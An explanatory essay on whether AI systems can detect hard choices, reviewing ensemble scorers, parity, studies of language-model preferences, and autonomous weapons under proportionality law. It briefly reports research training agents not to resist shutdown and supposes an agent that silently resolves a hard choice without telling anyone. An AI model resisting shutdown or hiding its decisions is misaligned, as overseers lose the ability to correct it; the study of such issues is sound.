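Chang wants a machine to stop and ask a person when it meets a hard choice. A delivery company that lets its robots choose between routes at random needs to know that both routes are eligible, and a committee can vote on a trade-off only if someone has noticed it. All three need software that can tell a hard choice from an easy one and from a tie.

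*Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* (Wang, 2025), an earlier version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the standard ways of building an agent with several objectives don't let it recognise a hard choice. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem*. It matters even to people who don't care how an agent resolves a hard choice, because an agent that misses one will still act. Its settings will determine what it does, and nobody will know that it faced a hard choice.

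### One score per candidate

The simplest way to handle several objectives is *scalarisation*, which gives each objective a weight and adds everything up into one number. Suppose the technology company's recruiters score Alex and Connie out of ten. Alex gets 8 for research and 4 for industry experience, and Connie gets 5 and 7.5. If w is the weight on research, then:

score = w × research + (1 − w) × industry

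Connie wins by 6.25 to 6.0 at w = 0.5, and Alex wins by 6.2 to 6.125 at w = 0.55. In either case, the program's output doesn't show that changing the weight by 0.05 would have reversed the result.

The two scores are equal only when w is 7/13 (about 0.538). This is a tie rather than a hard choice, because raising Alex's research score from 8 to 8.01 at that weight would put Alex ahead. Any formula that gives each candidate a single number has the same problem.

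### Candidates nobody beats outright

Engineers can also compare options on each objective separately, without weighting the objectives. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The rules that the liver researchers discarded were dominated. Alex and Connie are both *undominated*, since each is better than the other on at least one objective.

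Many candidates are undominated even though the choice between them is easy. Imagine Eve, who scores 8.1 for research and 0 for industry. She scores slightly higher than Alex on research, so Alex doesn't dominate her, but any recruiter who cared about industry experience would choose Alex immediately. Two candidates with identical scores don't dominate each other either, but they are tied. A program that only lists undominated options therefore can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or a tie.

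It also fails to account for large improvements. If Alex had 10 for research and 7.4 for industry, Connie would stay on the list because of her 7.5 for industry, although almost nobody would hesitate to choose Alex.

More objectives make the list less useful still. If every score is an independent random draw and no two are equal, the chance that neither of two candidates dominates the other is 50 per cent with two objectives and 99.8 per cent with ten. With ten objectives, a company that sent every such pair to a recruiter would leave the software very few comparisons to make.

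### Randomness as a warning sign

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and this variation may be a sign that a choice is hard. For example, a model might name Alex in about half of fifty attempts and Connie in the rest. The usual measure of this spread is *entropy*. With two possible answers, it is zero when the model always gives the same one and reaches its maximum of one bit when the split is even.

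Wang objects that entropy measures a model's uncertainty rather than whether a choice is hard. A model might be evenly split over which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life, though a reference table would settle the question. It might also answer "Connie" every time because people had to name a winner in its training data, even if neither candidate is better. High entropy could still help a company decide which pairs to examine more closely.

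Wang thinks the Identification Problem makes it harder to align AI systems with human values. An agent that treats one option as clearly best when people see a hard choice will behave in ways they find alien. Training an agent on people's preferences is also unreliable when people have no preference to report, and giving it several objectives to balance doesn't help if it can't detect when those objectives fail to settle the choice.

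### Scorers that have to agree

Wang's most promising remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of scorers that each weigh the objectives differently. The program goes ahead if all the scorers rank the same candidate first, and flags the choice as hard if they disagree. Wang explores the idea but does not build it.

Suppose the company includes every weight on research from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Candidate (research, industry) | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
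|---|---|---|---|
| Connie (5, 7.5) | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| Alex (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Alex with slightly better research (8.2, 4) | 5.68 | 6.1 | 6.52 |
| Alex with much better scores (10, 6) | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The scorers disagree about how to rank Alex and Connie. They still disagree when Alex's research score rises to 8.2, although they all rate the improved Alex above the original. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test. When Alex's scores are 10 and 6, the improvement is large enough that they all rank Alex first.

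The ensemble also handles the cases where the list of undominated options failed. Every scorer gives Alex a higher score than Eve, and gives two identical candidates the same score. The ensemble also needs very little computing power. With two objectives, each candidate's score changes linearly with w, so a program that finds the same winner at 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't have to check the weights in between.

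We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether one weight in the range is correct and we do not know which, as followers of Regan would say, or whether every weight in it is an acceptable way of making "better hire" precise, as Broome's account implies. The company has a reason to pay for research that would narrow the range if there is a correct weight to find, but such research would waste money if there is not.

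### Who sets the range

Every scorer from 0.4 to 0.53 ranks Connie first, and every scorer from 0.54 to 0.6 ranks Alex first. An engineer could therefore remove the hard choice by trimming the range at either end. Narrowing the range to a single weight turns the method into scalarisation. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the method brings back the list of undominated options, because one scorer then counts only industry experience and will never rank Alex above Connie unless Alex matches her there.

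The range can also commit a company to decisions it never considered. If Alex's industry score stays at 4, even a perfect 10 for research would not settle the choice, because the scorer at 0.4 would still rate Connie higher, by 6.5 to 6.4. If the range began at 0.45 instead, a research score of 9.3 would be enough. Few people asked to approve "0.4 to 0.6" would realise that they were deciding whether a perfect research score would let Alex beat Connie.

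A company could try to fit the range to its recruiters' judgments by showing them many pairs, letting them answer "neither", and looking for the range that best reproduces their answers. This seems sensible for one recruiter but causes problems with two. Suppose one recruiter's weights run from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0.55 to 0.7. The choice is easy for both of them, since the first would always hire Connie and the second Alex. A program that pooled their weights would flag the choice as hard, when in fact the recruiters disagree with each other. They might need a discussion or a vote more than a commitment.

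Whoever sets the range also decides how often people have to step in. A wider range flags more cases and makes more work for staff, so a supplier that advertises time savings has an incentive to keep the range narrow. The argument that the people affected should authorise the weights also applies to the range. Setting the range may itself be a hard choice, and somebody would still have to make it even if the software used an ensemble of ranges.

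### Chang's Parity Model

Chang has a more ambitious design in mind. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, describes a talk from February 2025 in which she argued that engineers build AI on two mistakes about value and proposed a design that avoids them. It has three main features:

- **Values as inputs.** Most systems use a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*, for what their designers care about. A hiring program might look for CVs that resemble those of current staff and so mark down good applicants who come from different backgrounds. Chang wants software to work mostly with evaluative facts, such as how reliable someone is.
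- **Small AI.** Chang would build many specialised systems and divide them up by the kind of value problem they deal with, not by practical task. Hiring a nurse and hiring a warehouse manager are both recruitment, for example, but what counts as merit differs a good deal.
- **Human input in hard choices.** The software flags these choices and leaves the commitment to a person.

In recruitment, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law, the hiring committee's answer would shape later decisions as well as the current one. The ensemble roughly illustrates how this could work. If the committee decided to favour industry experience when it chose Connie, the program could narrow its range to between 0.4 and 0.5, where every scorer ranks her higher. It would then stop referring similar pairs of candidates to the committee.

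Chang insists that the committee must actually commit. As Cheng reports, she accepts that a machine may be able to predict how people would commit, but thinks its values would drift away from theirs if it acted on the prediction and they never made the commitment. In the example, the program would stop flagging certain pairs because of a commitment that nobody had made. There is some reason to take this warning seriously even without accepting Chang's theory of will-based reasons. A committee that picked Connie because it was late on a Friday may not have wanted to favour industry experience for the next five years.

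The project meant to turn these ideas into software is small. It is one of 20 that received seed grants of up to £200,000 from the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine. The Faculty of Law describes it as a one-year effort using simplified models. Besides recruitment software, the team was prototyping an app that would ask users about a choice they face, work out whether it is hard, take them through the values at stake and invite them to commit.

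The team does not appear to have published any results by late 2026, so there is no public evidence of how often its software flags choices that people find hard or mistakenly flags easy ones.

Chang told Cherwell in February 2026 that recognising parity would take a fundamental rewiring of AI models and would be expensive. The table above suggests that flagging hard choices can be cheap once somebody has supplied good scores. Getting those scores is probably the expensive part, since research quality is much harder to measure than the number of papers.

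Laitinen and Sahlgren explain why plain facts are a poor guide to value. A tenth car adds far less to its owner's life than the first did. A machine with one part missing may be worthless even if the rest are fine. A big flea is still a small animal. In hiring, a program that gave Alex a fixed number of points for every paper would let enough minor papers outweigh any lack of industry experience. It would treat as easy some choices that the recruiters find hard, and an ensemble built on the same scores would inherit the error. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that robots must cope with these complications before they can recognise hard choices at all. Chang's demand for values as inputs seems aimed at the same weakness.

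### Data about pairs

If software has to learn parity from pairs, as Laitinen and Sahlgren argue, people would have to compare candidates in pairs and label one as better than, worse than, equal to or on a par with the other. The system would also have to learn which changes make a philosopher a stronger candidate, which do the same for a computer scientist, and which differences between the two lead the best human judges to call them on a par. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, so the labelling could quickly become expensive.

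Software doesn't always need a label for every pair. The ensemble works out from four scores and a range of weights that neither Alex nor Connie is better. For a hundred candidates with two scores each, it would need 200 scores and could then compare any pair without labels. A company could still label a sample of pairs to check whether the range matches people's judgments.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also regard the need for such data as a particular drawback of Chang's theory, because rival accounts use only transitive relations, but this seems to overstate the difference. Anyone who accepts the small-improvement test needs software that reproduces its pattern, whether they explain it by parity, incomparability or vagueness. Only someone who rejects one of the test's steps, as Regan and Hsieh do, can keep the simpler kind of ranking.

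They worry that any software that sorts candidates into ranks might put people who are exactly equal in the same rank as people who are on a par, with nothing to distinguish the two cases. An employer who broke ties by salary demands would then treat Alex and Connie as if they were tied.

### One scale or several

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single scale to the choices. They gave each outcome an average value and used random noise to explain why a model sometimes chose the outcome with the lower average. The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better, which suggests that models develop something like coherent preferences as they grow.

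That does not show that the models face no hard choices. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 pairs are easy and 50 are hard. A scale that matched the model on every easy pair and half of the hard ones would predict 97.5 per cent of its choices. The fit would look excellent, but the scale would still rank one option above the other in all 50 pairs where neither was better.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a pattern that no single scale can explain. They gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, four tasks with 50 items each. In each task, the models chose between two options: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should kill, which American city had more inhabitants, or which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings, so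 that a tendency to choose the first option could not distort the results.

If a model compares options on a single scale with independent noise, and it chooses A over B and B over C at least half of the time each, then it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

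A hard choice would break the same rule. Suppose a model prefers Alex+ to Alex 95 per cent of the time and is evenly split between Alex and Connie. If it rates all three on a single scale, it should prefer Alex+ to Connie at least 95 per cent of the time. If it does so only 53 per cent of the time, its choices fit the pattern that the small-improvement test treats as a sign of a hard choice.

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by supposing that each model contains several orderings and draws on one of them each time it answers. A statistical model built on this idea was better than a single ordering at predicting choices it had not been fitted to. Two orderings are enough to produce the pattern with Alex and Connie. If both rank Alex+ above Alex, but one places Connie below them and the other places Connie above them, a model that uses each ordering half the time always chooses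 Alex+ over Alex and splits evenly between Connie and either of them.

This closely resembles Wang's ensemble, except that a user normally sees only one answer. Someone who asks once gets a confident "Alex" and can't know that the next attempt would have produced "Connie". To use the hidden orderings as a warning, a developer would have to collect many answers and compare them.

However, disagreement between orderings is not a reliable sign of a hard choice, because it also appeared in the factual tasks. Chawla and colleagues estimate that Qwen 2.5 14B used the equivalent of about 4.5 orderings to compare half-lives, and OLMo 3 7B about 4.9 to compare city populations. These figures are rough because the method becomes less accurate at around five. Gemma 4 31B used only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, where hard choices seem most likely, and about three for the jokes. Confusion, as well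 as a conflict of values, can apparently produce several orderings.

The study also forced a choice every time, so no model could answer that neither option was better. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random, and they treat such responses as a coin toss in their statistical model. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a refusal might be the best evidence that a model has recognised a hard choice. Researchers could test this by checking whether refusals persist when one option gets slightly better and stop when it gets much better.

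### Training a machine to have no preference

Developers can also create preferential gaps on purpose. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents to have no preference about how long they kept running, so that they would not resist being switched off. Simple simulated agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay the shutdown. An agent's reward depended on the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in an episode of that length, and the reward shrank if the agent kept choosing the same length. The agents learned to choose more or less randomly between short and long episodes and to collect coins effectively in both.

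Adding one coin to the long episode would not make such an agent prefer it, because an agent that collects every coin gets full marks in either episode, however many coins there are. The lack of preference therefore remains after a small improvement, as it would in a hard choice. This is good evidence that engineers can build agents without complete preferences.

But the agent should still choose randomly even if the long episode contained a thousand extra coins, whereas a recruiter would hire Alex over Connie if Alex's record became good enough. The designers also decided beforehand which options the agent should have no preference between, so it never had to discover that a choice was hard. A recruitment program would have to do that when it was given a new pair of candidates.

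### Noticing that nothing follows

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested more directly whether language models can recognise when the information they have doesn't settle a comparison. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, they gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model, OSS-120B, sets of preferences and asked questions about them. Some of the questions had no answer. The models did much worse on these than on the rest, and in several settings they almost never identified the answer as undetermined.

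Suppose a manager has ranked four applicants from first to fourth and wants to hire two of them. The ranking doesn't show whether the manager would prefer the first and fourth together or the second and third. In comparisons like this, all four models nearly always chose the group that contained the top-ranked item, even when that group had 1 item and the other had 20. Their answers seldom stated that this choice relied on an assumption. Counting the answers that did state it as correct hardly changed the results.

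The models made different mistakes on questions about single items. When the stated preferences did not link two items, Claude and Gemini tended to invent a reason to rank them or to report the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often did the opposite, declaring two items incomparable when a longer chain of preferences did connect them. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped Gemini, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the answer was available. A company that adds a "hard choice" button could easily cause the same problem, because a model that presses it more often does not necessarily identify hard choices more accurately.

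These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may well do better. The test also concerns missing information, whereas the recruiters have already read everything about Alex and Connie, so a model would be wrong to ask for more. Still, in both tasks a model must detect that what it has been given does not rank the options, and it should not silently add a rule that does.

### Playing the part of a chooser

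A current language model may well answer that neither Alex nor Connie is the better hire, but Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice. On Wang's view, the model produces the text that a thoughtful person would produce, so it imitates someone facing the choice but does not face the choice itself.

This is plausible for a chatbot that writes a paragraph and stops, but less so for agents that work by themselves for hours or days. An agent that rebuilds a large program has to decide, for example, whether to make the code faster or easier to maintain. Its later steps depend on that decision, and people may use the software for years. If the agent is playing the part of an engineer, its choices still have real consequences, and its employer has good reason to care which option it takes.

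Wang could accept all this and still deny that the agent really chooses, because acting for a long time doesn't prove that an agent has aims of its own. But Chang's proposal only needs an agent that stops when it reaches a hard choice. It could do that without having its own aims, just as a thermostat can reliably detect that a room is cold without feeling cold.

In practice, the important part of Wang's claim is whether what an agent writes about a choice affects what it does. An agent could note in its plan that two designs are on a par and then build one of them without telling anybody. Hosseini and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Even when a model seemed to be aiming for a particular kind of solution, it often selected an outcome that didn't meet that solution's definition. An agent that takes on different roles on different occasions would also be unreliable, and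 the evidence of several orderings in one model makes that a reasonable fear.

Developers could test this without settling whether a machine has a mind. They could give an agent a long task with a choice like the one between Alex and Connie partway through, and tell it to pause only when neither option is better and the two are not equal. They would then repeat the task with one option slightly improved, with one greatly improved, and with two identical options. An agent that recognises hard choices should pause in the original task and after the slight improvement, but carry on after the great improvement and when the options are identical. It should do the same when the wording changes and when nobody has mentioned philosophy. None of the experiments described here tested agents this way.

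## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

If software cannot reliably recognise a hard choice, an army might prefer a weapon that never has to make one. Whether such a weapon is possible depends on what the laws of war require commanders to weigh before an attack, and how precisely they must weigh it.

### A rule without a common unit

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows armies to attack military targets even when they expect some civilians to die. Its rule of *proportionality*, set out in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule applies to what a commander could foresee when ordering the attack, so an order can break the rule even if the attack happens to harm no civilians.

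In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023), Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, divides the judgement into three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive given the advantage.

Software already helps estimate harm. It can predict, for example, whether a block of flats will collapse if a 2,000-pound bomb hits the bridge next to it, which Zając describes as "physics, not ethics". The estimate gets harder when the damage spreads. A strike on the bridge might also damage a power plant, and people might die because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. Zając thinks commanders must count these deaths too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise says they must count all reasonably foreseeable harm in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International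 Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it reissued in March 2026.

Military advantage is much harder to measure. According to a standard commentary on the protocol, it can consist only of ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened, but the value of either depends on the plan. A tank that blocks the main road of tomorrow's offensive matters a great deal, but much less if the general chooses another road.

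Deaths and captured ground have no common unit, so civilian harm and military advantage are incommensurable. Even the different kinds of civilian harm lack a common unit. Zając asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one, and how many families an army may make homeless to save a life. He thinks we would regard an exact answer, such as seven families but not eight, as a sign of insanity.

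Both sides of the comparison sometimes consist of lives. Zając retells the case of an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive out the people inside a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside, and killed them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must give roughly equal weight to the lives of its soldiers and those of enemy civilians, but that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate. So even a common unit doesn't give an exact limit, and commanders can rarely foresee how many lives an attack will save.

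Options with no common measure can still be compared. The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure, but the diagonal is longer. The law assumes that civilian harm and military advantage can also be compared. Zając expects reasonable people to agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one civilian to do so usually is not. Someone who believes that no military gain can justify an innocent death will reject the second judgement and the proportionality rule itself. That person never faces a hard choice about an attack that would kill civilians, because they would always reject it.

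### How much ranking "excessive" requires

Proportionality requires a commander to judge whether the harm from a particular attack is excessive, not to rank every possible attack by how well its advantage makes up for its harm. Ranking them all would constantly involve hard choices, but a commander can judge the clear cases without being able to rank the rest.

Many cases are unclear. Suppose a strike on a bridge is expected to kill eight civilians, and the commander's staff cannot say whether destroying the bridge is worth those deaths. If a smaller bomb reduced the expected deaths to seven, they might still be unable to say. This resembles the small-improvement test, but the staff can act without resolving the question if they have a default for doubtful cases.

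Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what that default should be. Yoram Dinstein, an authority on the law of war whom Zając cites, considers an attack "excessive" only if it is disproportionate beyond doubt, so an army may bomb the bridge. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, likewise makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". Adil Haque argues for the opposite ethical default. He says harming civilians is wrong unless justified, so soldiers should hold their fire unless an attack is clearly proportionate.

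A weapon could follow either default without judging a doubtful case. But eight people who would live under Haque's default would probably die under Dinstein's, so the choice of default is far more serious than most of the decisions it would settle.

Someone also has to decide which cases count as doubtful. J. D. Wright proposes classing both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. An attack is proportionate if the advantage is substantial and the harm marginal, and disproportionate if the reverse is true. When both are moderate, Wright would call the attack proportionate but advise against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając objects that officers would then have to argue about the meaning of "moderate". They would, but under Haque's default they could avoid most of that argument by leaving a wide margin.

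Tossing a coin would be a bad way to settle doubtful cases. A lottery between two patients is fair because both need a drug that only one can have, but the people living by the bridge are not competing with anyone for a scarce good. An army that holds its fire can often find another target or wait until the residents have left.

A narrow reading of "excessive" also leaves hard choices between lawful attacks. When several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires the commander to choose the one that endangers civilians least. This works like the dominance test for organ rules and needs no common measure of lives and military gains. But suppose bombing the bridge would stop enemy supplies for a week and kill an expected three civilians, while cratering a road would stop them for two days and kill nobody. If three deaths are not excessive, the proportionality rule permits both attacks.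 The choice between them could be hard in the strict sense, and a weapon that checked only for excessive harm would have no basis for making it.

### Whether experts agree

Zając doubts that machines could learn to judge proportionality from examples, partly because lawyers and ethicists may not be able to supply enough correctly solved cases. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that gives good reason for that doubt.

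The researchers recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and an attack on a fairly small air base. In both descriptions, the army could not gain the same advantage with less harm.

About nine in ten academics, an even larger share of officers and about seven in ten members of the public accepted each target as legitimate. Those who did could then permit the attack only if it endangered no civilians, permit it despite almost any number of civilian deaths, name the largest number of deaths they would accept, or say they had no reasoned answer.

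The table gives the median number of deaths among participants who named one. The range in brackets covers the middle half of their answers.

| Target | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (30 to 200) | 47.5 (10 to 100) |
| Air base | 50 (15 to 100) | 50 (20 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. The researchers proposed a modest standard of agreement, under which the middle half of the answers should span a range no wider than the median. None of the four groups of experts (American academics, non-American academics, American officers and Israeli officers) met this standard for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest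 from it, with a range 5.43 times the median for the same target. Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience made much difference. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

Expertise did help in some ways. Most experts avoided the two extreme answers, while the public split fairly evenly among all three. On average, academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should. In *Unreliable protection*, the journal version of the study, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues also count resistance to bias as a mark of reliability. Some participants first had to consider an attack that would kill 30 civilians, and this arbitrary number influenced academics and the public but had no detectable effect on officers.

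The experts understood the rule but did not agree on how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody can name the coefficient by which to multiply military value to get the permitted number of deaths.

The disagreement may not be entirely about that coefficient. In a response published with the study, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests that participants may also have differed over how much military advantage the attacks would bring. Better intelligence could reduce that kind of disagreement. The question also required a single maximum, so an officer who had doubts about every figure between 20 and 200 deaths could not report them. The disagreement also does not show that any officer found the choice hard, since one may have been sure of 30 and another equally sure of 200.

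Still, a developer who wanted a weapon to copy expert judgement would have a serious problem. The officers' median answer for the headquarters was 50, but a few gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean to 11,448. A program that learned one number from these answers would settle on the mean if it minimised the average squared error, and on the median if it minimised the average absolute error. An engineer's routine choice between these two measures of error could therefore change the permitted number of deaths more than two-hundredfold.

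Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan conclude that experts agree only about extreme cases, and suggest that the drafters may have meant only these by "excessive". In doubtful cases they recommend that states hold their fire, except perhaps in wars that threaten a state's existence. They also point out that holding fire can lead to innocent deaths, since an enemy that is spared may attack civilians.

Others object to concentrating on the number of deaths. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar who also responded to the study, regards proportionality mainly as a duty of care, which requires commanders to gather intelligence, plan to spare civilians, warn them where possible and investigate any deaths afterwards. Cohen writes that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, and that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed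 to take precautions. *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 follow-up to the experiment, interprets the rule through virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person who acts. A commander could satisfy both accounts while using an autonomous weapon, but would have to take more care than entering a number requires.

### Keeping the judgement with people

Zając accepts that, for the foreseeable future, no weapon will be able to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. He asks whether people can instead make that judgement before launching the weapon, and describes three ways to do so.

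The simplest option is to use an autonomous weapon only where there are no civilians. That would cover most targets at sea and almost all of those in the air, as well as some in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Armies mostly do this already. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually with civilians absent or fenced out. It also reports that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Landmines are the exception. They are simple autonomous weapons, since the victim sets them off, and armies have used them with far fewer restrictions.

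If the area really is empty, there is no civilian harm to weigh when a weapon is used this way. But a civilian who wandered in would be in great danger from a weapon whose users had assumed nobody was there.

Commanders can also judge each strike beforehand. A general might decide that destroying a particular rail link justifies up to five expected civilian deaths, and send a weapon that estimates the number when it arrives and attacks only if the estimate is five or lower. Human pilots already carry out strikes under limits like this. Zając thinks the machine's estimate might even be less biased than a pilot's, since a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may understate the expected harm.

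But the general's judgement can go out of date. Zając expects a rail link to be about as important tomorrow as it is today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences might lose its importance within an hour. The ICRC also considers advance instructions insufficient, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel a strike if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

### Pricing a tank

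Zając's most controversial proposal is for commanders to assign each type of target an acceptable level of civilian harm, which he calls a "price tag". A weapon could then hunt for tanks or artillery in a given area without anyone having picked out a particular tank.

Suppose that for the next three days, in one sector of the front, commanders accept up to 2 expected civilian deaths for destroying a tank and up to 0.2 for a supply truck. If the weapon finds a tank beside a farmhouse, it attacks if it estimates 1.6 expected deaths but not if it estimates 2.3. The commanders have fixed an exchange rate in which one tank justifies as many expected deaths as ten trucks. The weapon faces no hard choice because people have already chosen the weights, as they had for the liver formula.

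A limit on expected deaths can also hide differences that matter to a commander. An attack that is almost certain to kill two people has about 2 expected deaths, the same as an attack with a 1 per cent chance of killing 200 people in a shelter. An army that wanted to rule out the second attack would need a separate limit on the worst case.

The number becomes wrong when the tank's military value changes. If the tank moves onto the road that tomorrow's offensive will use, destroying it might justify five deaths, but the weapon will still hold off at 2.3. Zając is content with this mistake because it protects civilians. He would have the weapon count only the general benefit of destroying enemy equipment and ignore any special importance the tank has acquired.

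It is much worse if the tank's value falls. The crew may have abandoned it, or their unit may be about to surrender, and the weapon would still attack at a cost of up to 2 deaths for almost no military advantage. Zając replies that soldiers who are out of contact make the same mistake, and that commanders should allow for what the weapon cannot detect. Suppose a quarter of the tanks it detects are abandoned and destroying them brings no advantage. An average detected tank is then worth three-quarters as much as a working one, so the commanders could cut the limit from 2 deaths to 1.5.

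That would correct the average but not the individual strikes, so people living beside an abandoned tank could still be killed for no military advantage. The calculation also depends on the permitted number of deaths rising in exact proportion to military value, although Zając himself denies that anyone can judge proportionality so precisely.

Zając has a better answer to Louise Doswald-Beck, who says that nobody can state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. He agrees that no exact number exists, but argues that every target has some number of deaths that would be clearly excessive and some lower number that clearly would not. If so, commanders can set a limit low enough to be clearly acceptable, and accept that the weapon will not carry out some lawful attacks.

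The ensemble of scorers described earlier offers a way to do this. An army could ask ten officers for the most civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a tank, and set the lowest answer as the weapon's limit. The weapon would then attack only when none of the ten would object. But one officer may answer zero, and then the weapon can attack only when the expected number of civilian deaths is zero. If the army leaves that officer out, it is trimming the range to get the result it wants, as an engineer could do with the weights for Alex and Connie.

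Zając defends the use of a formula by comparing it with the rules that doctors use to allocate vaccines and emergency treatment. The comparison supports applying a rule consistently, but medical rules distribute a benefit among people who all need it, while a formula that assigns a value to civilian harm permits an army to kill people who gain nothing from the attack and have no say in that value.

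### Thresholds in recent wars

Armies have also set casualty thresholds for strikes by human pilots. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all.

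In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews in which Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, an AI system used in the war in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to the magazine, the army decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, and on several occasions it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. The Israeli military replied that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually rather than by category, and does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive.

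The American threshold determined who had to approve a strike, so 29 expected deaths could still have been excessive and 31 could have been acceptable. The numbers that +972 reported set limits for whole categories of people, which makes them much closer to Zając's price tags, although people approved the strikes. In its reply, the Israeli military denied setting limits by category.

If the magazine's account is accurate, it is a warning about setting fixed limits on civilian deaths. Zając wants a limit so low that few reasonable people would call the harm excessive. On Hurka's view, if a strike's only benefit were saving soldiers, it would have to save roughly 15 of them to justify killing 15 civilians. It is hard to believe that killing one junior fighter usually saves that many. An army under pressure can quickly raise its limits, and an autonomous weapon would apply the higher limits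 just as reliably.

### The case for delegation

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and have no need to protect themselves. Zając adds that a robot can let the enemy shoot first, or sacrifice itself to spare civilians, in ways that no army could demand of a person.

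These would be real benefits, but most of them help an army carry out a decision well rather than decide how many deaths are excessive. Arkin's proposal includes a table like Wright's with more rows and columns, and Zając thinks it has the same problem of vague categories. A remotely controlled drone can also wait for the enemy to shoot first, so an army can get some of these benefits without letting a machine select the target. Autonomy helps most when the enemy jams communications or events move too fast for an operator, but in those conditions nobody can correct a bad estimate.

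News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, and some governments hold that this law is sufficient. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and five other countries proposed draft articles under which commanders would have to consider, among other things, whether civilians were likely to be present while the weapon was active and how well it selected targets. A directive that the US Department of Defense issued in January 2023 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it likewise doesn't require a person to approve each target.

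The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and imposes strict limits, but says states disagree about what those limits are. A government could accept the American wording and still not know whether a commander exercises appropriate judgement over a strike by deciding two days earlier how much civilian harm a given military advantage would justify.

### The case against

The ICRC's main argument is that a person who activates an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The user therefore has to make sure in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. In a city, where civilians move about and a damaged pipe can cut off a hospital's water, there are far too many possible strikes to assess. This problem would remain even if Regan were right and there were an exact exchange rate between lives and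 military advantage, because the commander would not know which quantities to put into it.

The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow the rest only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians. It would also limit how long and over how wide an area they operate.

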